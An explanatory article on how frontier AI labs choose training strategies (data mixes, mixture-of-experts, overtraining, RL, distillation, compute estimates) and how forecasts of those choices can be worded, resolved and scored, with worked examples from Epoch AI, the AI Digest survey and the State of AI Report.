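# Which development strategies frontier AI labs adopt, and how forecasts of them can be tested

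## How frontier models are built and what a lab can choose

A frontier AI lab is a company whose best models are among the most capable at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. These companies build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A lab's development strategy is how it decides to use its money, chips, data and researchers' time to build a better model.

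A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters in stages.

The leading companies keep most of the details secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, lists this lack of public information among the main gaps in the evidence. Two other developers have been more open. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft AI published *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a long technical report on a larger commercial model.

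### Collecting text and pre-training on it

Developers begin by gathering web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. They remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted material, then decide in what proportions to mix the rest. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text.

A lab can add synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written or rewritten, to the training mix. Synthetic data can add to the supply of good text on a subject, which is limited when humans write all of it. Microsoft AI, which kept model-written text out of pre-training, had about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics and trained on them five times on average. A model can write as much mathematics as the lab is willing to pay for, but the text may carry over that model's errors and tendencies.

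Labs settle questions such as which data mixture to use by training many small models first, but the results don't always hold for larger models. Microsoft AI compared a training mixture that was about half code with one that leaned heavily on science and engineering text. In a small model, the science-heavy mixture did better on a test of scientific text. In a model more than four times the size, the code-heavy mixture overtook it midway through training. Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two science sources with a lot of near-duplicate text, which helped the small model but gave the large one little further benefit.

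Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

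With a fixed budget, a lab can pre-train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. It also has to choose how much of the model to use for each token. A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), some layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Microsoft AI's model has 512 experts in each such layer and the router picks 8, so only about 35 billion of its roughly 1 trillion parameters are active for any given token. The chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory, but the amount of arithmetic grows only with the number of active ones.

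### Mid-training, post-training and deployment

In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from text that developers choose to build particular skills, above all mathematics, science and code. Developers also include longer documents so that the model can handle longer inputs. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens to build skills and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to extend the length of input the model could handle.

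*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as preparation for reinforcement learning. The model should already have some tendency to check its work, abandon a bad approach and split a problem into parts, because reinforcement learning can then amplify that tendency. The guide cites the OctoThinker experiment, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen model but failed on Meta's Llama. It attributes the difference to mid-training, which had been rich in reasoning text for Qwen but not for Llama. If that is right, a mid-training decision that takes little compute limits what a lab can achieve with a lot of compute later.

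Post-training is everything after that. Ettinger and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally used reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the training software makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Human judges may provide the score. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code, which researchers call RL with verifiable rewards. Developers use RL to get models to produce a useful chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards its answer.

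A lab has to divide its chips between pre-training and RL. According to Microsoft AI, pre-training and mid-training supply broad knowledge but leave open how the model should behave, how it should work through long tasks and how much computation it should spend on a question. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, pre-training, mid-training and training on long documents took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about 9. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the research behind the training recipe, and the model is well short of the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

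A lab can pay people to write the examples for post-training, generate them with its own models, or take them from somebody else's models. Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher). It can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. It also notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher. Distillation overlaps with the use of synthetic data. For example, a lab does both when it trains a model on web pages that a stronger model has rewritten.

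After testing, the lab deploys the model, usually inside a product with a chat window, web search and content filters. For each use, the lab pays for inference, the computation that produces the output, and longer outputs cost more. Ettinger and colleagues made two versions of Olmo 3 from the same base model. Think writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, while Instruct answers directly, for users who care more about speed. A lab can also let the model determine the length. Microsoft's product page *MAI Thinking 1* describes reasoning effort that varies with the complexity of the prompt.

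### Counting the compute

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one addition or one multiplication is one operation. For training, the usual rule of thumb is

$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP per active parameter in the forward pass and about 4 in the backward pass, for each training token. As a token passes forward through the network, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains, every layer needs two sets of gradients,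 one for its inputs and one for its weights.

The rule that later authors take from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones in the same text. That computation is relatively small as long as the model's internal width is more than a twelfth of the length of the text in tokens. Microsoft AI's model has a width of 6,656 and saw 16,384 tokens at a time in pre-training. A twelfth of 16,384 is about 1,365, so the approximation is fair here. It gets worse with very long texts.

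For 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the rule gives

$$6 \times (35 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Mid-training on another 3.55 trillion tokens brings the total to about $7.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Counting all of the roughly 1 trillion parameters instead of only the active ones would give $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for pre-training, nearly thirty times too much. Microsoft AI pre-trained on 8,192 chips with a nominal speed of $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second each and reports using somewhat more than 20% of that speed. At exactly 20%, and with no interruptions, pre-training would take about 18 days. Training compute in this sense covers only the final run. Experiments add a non-negligible amount, since Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models just to study data mixtures.

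Inference uses only the forward pass, so it takes about $2 \times N$ FLOP per token, or $7 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP for the same model. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes $3.5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, and an answer that totals 20,000 tokens with its chain of thought requires forty times as much.

A lab pays for training once and for inference at every use. A training token costs three times as much as an inference token, so total spending on inference equals spending on training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, or 90 trillion in the example. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from the research institute Epoch AI, starts from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company was then generating around 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the example model would reach 90 trillion in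 about two and a half years. Heavier use or longer answers would shorten that time. Within limits, a lab can also use more compute at inference to make up for less in training, or the reverse.

In RL, the model generates attempts and then trains on them. Generating takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training takes 6, as in pre-training. If the model trains on every attempt once, RL takes about a third more compute per token than pre-training.

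### Why labs train small models on so many tokens

A lab that cared only about training would choose the split between parameters and tokens that gives the best model for its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out this split in 2022 and tested it with a model named Chinchilla. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, and that the most efficient ratio for dense models was around 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model on more tokens than that is called overtraining, and it is usually a deliberate choice.

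The reason is the inference bill. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the quality of the model and looked for the parameter count that minimises training and inference compute together:

$$6 N D_{\text{training}} + 2 N D_{\text{inference}}$$

$N$ appears in both terms. A smaller model needs more training tokens to reach the same quality, which raises the first term, but it takes less compute to serve, which lowers the second. The second term matters more as use grows. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Serving that model would take $5.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while serving a model with 7 billion parameters would take $2.8 \times 10^{22}$. Training the smaller model to the same quality takes about $0.7 \times 10^{22}$ more FLOP, so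 the net saving is $1.7 \times 10^{22}$, or 17% of the total. With the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the saving rises to 28%.

Microsoft AI also trained a smaller model on more data than the training optimum, at a larger scale. It used 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active parameter, while the company puts the optimum for its sparse design at around 100 to 200. At 150 tokens per active parameter, the same $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would have trained a model with about 84 billion active parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. That model would presumably have been better, but generating each token would have taken 2.4 times as much compute. Using less compute per token also helps the lab itself when it generates RL attempts and synthetic data.

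Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no point at which more data stopped helping. But they trained only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, at 10,000, and the gains at high ratios were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios would predict. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that a model below a certain size cannot learn the rare and complex tasks in its data, however much data it gets, because common tasks take up its capacity. A lab also has to fix the model's size before training starts, so it has to guess how many people will use it.

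### Why outsiders try to forecast these choices

Chip makers and electricity suppliers plan years ahead, and their plans depend on what labs do. A huge pre-training run needs many chips working together for weeks, while long answers create demand that grows with the number of users. Labs' choices also matter to regulators when a rule applies above a threshold of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla discusses a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The proposal would require approval for training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP and prohibit those above $10^{24}$. The example run uses six times the upper limit. Such a rule would catch less if labs could get the same capabilities by using more compute at inference. Safety methods also depend on how a model is trained. Developers can remove dangerous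 material from the training text, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but this protects less if they later distil from a model that has learned that material. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that no single failure is decisive. A lab that changes how it trains may unintentionally weaken one of those safeguards.

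## How a forecast about lab strategy is stated and tested

Forecasts about AI labs come in three kinds. A capability forecast predicts what models will be able to do, for example that some model will score 80% on a programming benchmark by the end of the year. An input forecast predicts the resources used to build them, such as the FLOP in the largest training run or the money a company spends on chips. A strategy forecast predicts how labs will develop their models, for example that most labs will pre-train on synthetic data, or that a certain lab will stop scaling up pre-training and put its extra compute into RL.

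A forecaster can be right about one kind of forecast and wrong about another. A lab can reach 80% on a benchmark by doing a larger pre-training run, using more RL, or distilling from a stronger model. It can also double its training compute without changing its method.

### Why strategy is hard to observe

Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it. Inputs are harder to see, but they leave traces outside the lab. Epoch AI, for instance, tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits. Training methods leave almost no such traces, so outsiders mostly depend on what the lab chooses to publish.

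Labs have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, found that the average score out of 100 fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The average was 37 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Part of the fall in 2025 may have occurred because the researchers made the criteria stricter that year and added four companies that scored badly. What companies hide matters more here than the average, and they were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models after release. A United Nations University summary of the *AI Index Report* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing details such as parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for some of their largest systems.

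The terms in a forecast can also be read in different ways. For example, people disagree about what counts as synthetic data. A textbook chapter that a model writes from scratch clearly counts, and a human-written web page that a model only selects for training doesn't. Web pages that a model rephrases or translates fall in between. A lab could call these "augmented" or "cleaned" data and truthfully deny that it generates its training text. Chatbots also wrote some of the pages on the web, so a lab can train on synthetic text without having decided to.

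A lab can also use a method without announcing it. It has little reason to tell competitors about a method that works, and even less reason to say that it trained on a competitor's outputs. So if a lab hasn't mentioned a method, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't use it.

### What can count as evidence

The best evidence on strategy is a technical report in which the developer describes how it trained the model. The people who write it know how the model was trained, but they can mislead by leaving out details. The phrase "high-quality curated data", for example, is compatible with nearly every strategy. A report also covers only one model, and the lab may train the next one differently. System cards, which labs publish alongside a model to describe its testing and risks, come from the same people but tend to contain less about training. The transparency index found that companies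 usually disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks even when they keep their data and compute secret.

One reason to rank company filings first is that a company that sells shares to the public can face legal penalties for false statements. But filings record finances rather than development methods, and the dates they cover may not match the training run. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI used their listing documents to study research spending, although the accounts didn't cover all of 2025.

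Executives' statements come third. They are sometimes the only first-hand evidence about a closed model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. If accurate, his statement rules out distillation from a larger model, which no outside measurement could have done. But executives speak loosely, have products to sell, and often describe plans, which don't count as adoption without a released model.

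Outside estimates of compute are less direct. When a lab has published the number of parameters and training tokens, the $6ND$ rule gives a decent figure. Otherwise, Epoch AI sometimes works backwards from benchmark scores and marks the result as low-precision. It used this method to estimate $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We can check that estimate against Amodei's statement by converting it to a cost. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its nominal $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second would need about 25 million hours, which costs about $50 million at $2 an hour. At 20% or 60% of the nominal speed, the cost would be about $100 million or $34 million. The estimate is compatible with Amodei's statement, but an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two would also pass this check.

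Estimating compute from benchmark scores has a worse problem when the forecast is about strategy. If a lab kept pre-training at the same size and gained ten points through better RL, the method would attribute the gain to more training compute and miss the change in strategy. Figures from Epoch AI suggest that such errors could be large. Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 at $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-5 at only $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, although GPT-5 scores slightly higher on an index that combines many benchmarks (150 against 147). Epoch labels both compute figures "Speculative", so the true ratio may be quite different from the 7.6 they imply.

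Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. In an earlier article, an Epoch AI writer gave a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Forecasters can use such a figure to put a limit on what the labs could have trained, but not to work out how the labs divided the chips between experiments, training and serving customers.

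The weakest evidence is a model's price and speed. Each output token takes about $2N$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of active parameters, so a fast, cheap model probably has few of them. But the lab may instead have better chips, serve more users at once, use less precise arithmetic or sell at a loss. Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Prices are falling that fast for many reasons, so a price cut alone can't show that a lab has adopted a sparser design or distilled a smaller model.

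### Four ways to make the forecast

Trend extrapolation means continuing a quantity at its past rate of growth. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Over three years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125, while the ends of the interval give 64 and 216, so the forecast is uncertain by a factor of more than three even if the trend continues. A larger weakness is that the calculation doesn't explain why the trend should continue. The method also requires past data, which exist for training compute, but nobody outside the labs has them for the share of synthetic text in closed models' training data.

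A forecaster can improve a trend extrapolation by stopping it at a known limit. Training runs have been getting longer, but a company that trains for too long ends up with a model built on old chips and methods, when it could have waited and started with better ones. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Runs that start at 100 days and lengthen by 31% a year reach nine months in under four years, while runs that lengthen by 13% a year take more than eight years to get there. A forecaster can similarly calculate when a fast-growing quantity will overtake a slow-growing one, such as RL compute overtaking pre-training compute.

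Even if the limit on run length is right, it mainly shows that something has to change. Once runs can't get longer, total compute may grow more slowly, or labs may use more chips, perhaps spread over several data centres. Forecasting which of these will happen requires a separate argument.

That argument is often that labs will choose the cheaper of two methods that give the same result. The case for overtraining small models has this form, since smaller models are cheaper to run. But outsiders rarely know the costs, and results that are called the same may differ in ways that matter to a lab. Distillation, for example, may be cheap but unattractive to a lab that wants to surpass the teacher model. Evidence for such arguments also tends to be thin. Epoch AI tested the idea that companies catching up with the frontier need fewer experiments, and found that MiniMax fitted it while Z.ai didn't.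 It had only three data points in all and called the evidence inconclusive.

The last method starts from a base rate, the share of comparable labs that already use the technique. Suppose that 7 of 8 labs use it and the question is whether a ninth will. The raw share is 0.875, but with so few cases that is too confident. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard correction. It assumes that each lab adopts the technique with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others, and that before looking at any lab every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $s$ adoptions among $n$ labs, the expected value of $p$ is

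$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If 7 out of 8 labs use a technique, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of $(7+1)/(8+2) = 0.8$. This is the same as adding one imaginary lab that uses the technique and one that doesn't. The rule never gives exactly 0 or 1, which seems right for an industry that changes its methods every year or two.

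Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies. Suppose that five of the seven labs took the technique from one published recipe. Then there were three independent decisions to adopt (one for the group of five and one each for the other two) and one decision not to. Laplace's rule now gives $(3+1)/(4+2) \approx 0.67$. If all seven copied a single source, it gives $(1+1)/(2+2) = 0.5$. Copying reduces the amount of evidence, so the tally should count for less and knowledge about the ninth lab for more. It doesn't always make adoption less likely. If the ninth lab is known to follow the same recipes, the probability may well be above 0.8.

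The eight labs may also be unrepresentative, because labs that publish their training methods mostly release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These labs usually have far less compute. Epoch AI estimates training compute of $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ for DeepSeek-V3.2, each about a hundredth of its figure for Grok 4. A lab with less compute has more reason to distil from another lab's model and may need synthetic text more. If 7 of 8 open-weight labs use a technique and nothing is known about five closed ones, the share across all thirteen could be anywhere from 7/13 (54%) to 12/13 (92%).

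Labs that release model weights don't always disclose their training methods either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek a score of 32 and Alibaba 26, while IBM received 95. So even among open-weight labs, only a few fully document their methods.

### From a vague claim to a question

"Labs will move to synthetic data" sounds like a forecast, but almost any future would fit it. It doesn't specify which labs, how much data, which stage of training or by when. A version that evidence could settle might read:

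> By 31 December 2027, will at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have released a model for which at least 10% of the tokens processed in pre-training came from text written or rewritten by a model?

The forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the rule for judging it later. Here the accepted sources could be technical reports, system cards, company filings and on-the-record statements by named executives, published by 31 March 2028. The answer is yes if these sources show at least three of the five labs at or above 10%. It is no if they show at least three labs below 10% in every model released by the deadline, because then at most two could qualify. Otherwise the question stays undecided.

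Small choices in a forecast's wording can reverse its result. Suppose a lab trains once on 18 trillion tokens of human text and four times on 0.5 trillion synthetic tokens. Synthetic text is then 10% of the tokens processed in training (2 out of 20 trillion) but only 2.7% of the distinct tokens collected.

A forecast that uses a fixed list of labs may miss a newcomer or an important Chinese lab, as Nuño Sempere points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. His forecasting group instead defined a leading lab as one that had carried out a training run in the last two years within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever at the time. This definition covers newcomers, but it requires good compute data. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the cut-off would be $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Moonshot would qualify with Kimi K2.5, at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, but DeepSeek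 would not qualify with DeepSeek-V3.2, at $4.2 \times 10^{24}$. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than the likely error in either.

Even FLOP can be ambiguous. Sempere asks whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two, and which numerical precision to use. The usual count is two, so a run of $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would fall below a threshold of $10^{26}$ if each pair counted as one.

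The rule for resolving a question when evidence is missing probably matters most. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a lab uses a technique and thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab will say so if it does. If silence counts as "no", the right forecast is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, because the question is now about whether the lab will disclose the technique. If silence leaves the question undecided, the forecast can remain about the technique itself, but many questions will never be resolved.

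### Scores and verdicts

A forecaster who gives a probability can get a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (f - o)^2$$

A forecast of 0.7 scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

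Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and says so expects $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Stating 1 instead raises the expected score to 0.30, and stating 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

A forecast that an event will "probably" happen can't be scored because it doesn't give a probability. One reader may take it to mean 0.55 and another 0.95. If the event doesn't happen, the first reading scores 0.30 and the second 0.90 (lower is better), and the forecaster can claim to have meant the first. Even when a forecast gives a number, a single score doesn't prove much, since an event with a probability of 0.7 should fail to happen three times in ten. It takes a series of forecasts to show whether events that a forecaster puts at 0.7 happen about 70% of the time.

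Many forecasts about labs have no probability attached, but one can still judge whether the event happened. Three verdicts are enough:

- *Confirmed*: a developer's own document, a filing or an on-record statement shows that the event happened by the stated date.
- *Refuted*: the date has passed and evidence of the same standard shows that the event didn't happen, or such evidence has already made it impossible.
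- *Undecided*: the date is still ahead and the event hasn't happened, or the available evidence can't settle the matter, or two reasonable readings of the forecast give different answers.

Outside estimates can support a verdict of "confirmed" or "refuted" only if the whole plausible range lies on one side of the forecast's threshold. A lab's silence can refute a forecast only if the forecaster made disclosure part of the claim. Undecided forecasts get no Brier score, which can distort a forecaster's record because the missing cases are likely to be those where labs had something to hide.

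### Thirty models above $10^{26}$ FLOP

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) contains a dated forecast that shows these problems. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models that had used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to around 30 by the start of 2027, about 80 by 2028 and over 200 by 2030. It estimated that the first such model, xAI's Grok-3, had appeared in February 2025.

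The calculation begins with the largest training run of each year. Its compute depends on the money spent on chips, their speed per dollar and the length of the run. For example, $10 billion buys about 278,000 H100 chips at $36,000 each, including servers and networking. At 40% of their nominal speed, they perform about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP per second, or $9.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 100 days. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP therefore needs roughly $1 billion of chips for the same period.

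Epoch AI then compared the training compute of each year's models with that of the year's largest, from 2010 to 2024. Every year, a few models were close to the largest and many were far below it. Epoch AI adjusted this distribution for the number of models it expected near the frontier, meaning those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it projected the total number of notable models per year, drew that many at random from the adjusted distribution, and counted those above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

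In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the total number of models grows 18% a year, and the number near the frontier grows 11%. The "conservative" scenario gives about 10 models by 2027, and the "aggressive" scenario gives about 80. In the early years, the result is most sensitive to the number of models near the frontier, so the forecast for 2027 depends largely on how many developers can keep up with the leader.

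To count as notable, a model must be publicly known, involve a new training run, and meet a criterion such as state-of-the-art performance, many citations or a high training cost. DeepSeek-R1 is a post-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, so the two count as one. Legal definitions can differ. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's SB-53 uses the same $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold but counts compute from later fine-tuning and RL as well as pre-training.

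There doesn't seem to be a published count for autumn 2026 to compare with the forecast. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold. That looks low against a projection of 10 by 2026, but the count includes only models that analysts had an estimate for. A table Epoch AI compiled in 2026 has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all flagship models of that year. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run.

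If the largest training run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, it would have reached about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by September 2026. We can't tell from the public data whether the labs have fallen behind that trend or have kept up with it but stopped publishing enough to confirm it.

The forecast is still undecided because the start of 2027 hasn't arrived, and it may stay undecided afterwards. "Around 30" has no stated margin, so suppose we read it as "at least 30". The number of models whose compute is reliably estimated to be above $10^{26}$ is a lower bound on the true count, so the forecast is confirmed if that number reaches 30. If it stops at 8, the forecast could still be right, because other models may have crossed the threshold in secret. The forecast is refuted only if the count stays below 30 after adding every notable new model whose compute might be above $10^{26}$.

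This group could be large. When Epoch AI made the forecast, its trends implied 88 notable models in 2025, 61 of them with compute estimates. The other 27 are almost as many as the forecast total, although many would be small. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between November 2025 and April 2026. These could add between zero and five to the count, depending on how many had their own pre-training run.

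In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) separately forecast that 103 to 306 models would be above a regulatory compute threshold by the end of 2028. Giving a range avoids the argument about what "around" means, but it doesn't help with the missing data. Neither forecast is about strategy, because a model that crosses $10^{26}$ FLOP counts once whether the lab used pre-training, RL or both.

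### Track records

The best-documented recent test of AI forecasts is a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions and the rules for judging them, and Epoch AI analysed the results after 2025 ended. Most of the 421 respondents came through X and a newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so the sample was not a cross-section of experts.

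| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
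| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look very accurate, but some respondents had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported 24% on FrontierMath. According to Binksmith and colleagues, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The RE-Bench result is also less exact than it looks because it is based on five of the seven tasks.

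Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that, which was at the upper end of the growth rates many respondents used, gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in four areas. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had raised all three ratings. The medians' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The median for the fourth area, persuasion, was 40%, but it cannot be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

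Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, but they show how much the resolution rule can matter. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the CBRN question ambiguous as well. If they had, the average would have been 0.14. The decision to resolve the question, made after the forecasts, moved the group's average from fairly good to slightly worse than a coin toss.

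None of the survey's questions asked about lab strategy. Five were about benchmark scores, the risk ratings were about OpenAI's judgment of capability, and the last two covered money and public opinion. The respondents' explanations came closest to discussing strategy. Some expected labs to avoid reporting progress on Cybench because a high score would attract scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the respondents' forecasts were too low.

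The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer forecasting record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. By the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The ten predictions graded in 2026 did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses.

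The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* includes a list of grades for past predictions. A few of these concern lab strategy, but most are about other topics, such as investment, regulation and films. The authors give a reason for each grade and warn readers to be suspicious of the partial grades. They don't attach probabilities to the predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and a hit rate by itself depends on how daring the predictions were.

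In 2022, the forecasters predicted that a state-of-the-art language model would be trained on ten times more data than Chinchilla. They counted this as a hit because GPT-4 had reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens, against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. That is only 9.3 times as much, and OpenAI hadn't confirmed the GPT-4 figure, so "undecided" would be the safer verdict. The same year, they also predicted that DeepMind would train a multimodal RL model with 10 billion parameters. They marked this as a miss because they found no publicly disclosed research of this kind and assumed that none had been done.

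A 2024 prediction was that frontier labs would make "meaningful changes" to how they collect data once copyright cases began reaching trial. The forecasters counted it as a hit because of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid content partnerships. The partnerships are some evidence of a change in practice, but the settlement is mainly a payment for what Anthropic had already done. The forecasters also counted as a hit a 2023 prediction about a large AI company and an inference chip business. They say they never edit the original wording, yet they note that the 2024 edition broadened this prediction to "acquires or builds".

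They predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody did so in time, though they now say that spending later passed that level. This input forecast got the direction right and the date wrong, which they consider their most common kind of mistake. One of their open predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define artificial general intelligence, so they will have to decide afterwards what they meant.

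Sempere's essay lists reasons why forecasting AI is difficult, but it does not test any forecasts of strategy or capability. Its other reasons help explain why records like these are so thin. Forecasters improve by making predictions and seeing the results, but a question about the 2030s gives no feedback for years. Most forecasters are hobbyists, and platforms reward them for answering many questions quickly, so few will spend a week reading technical reports to work out how a lab trains its models. Some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve only when it is too late to use the answer.

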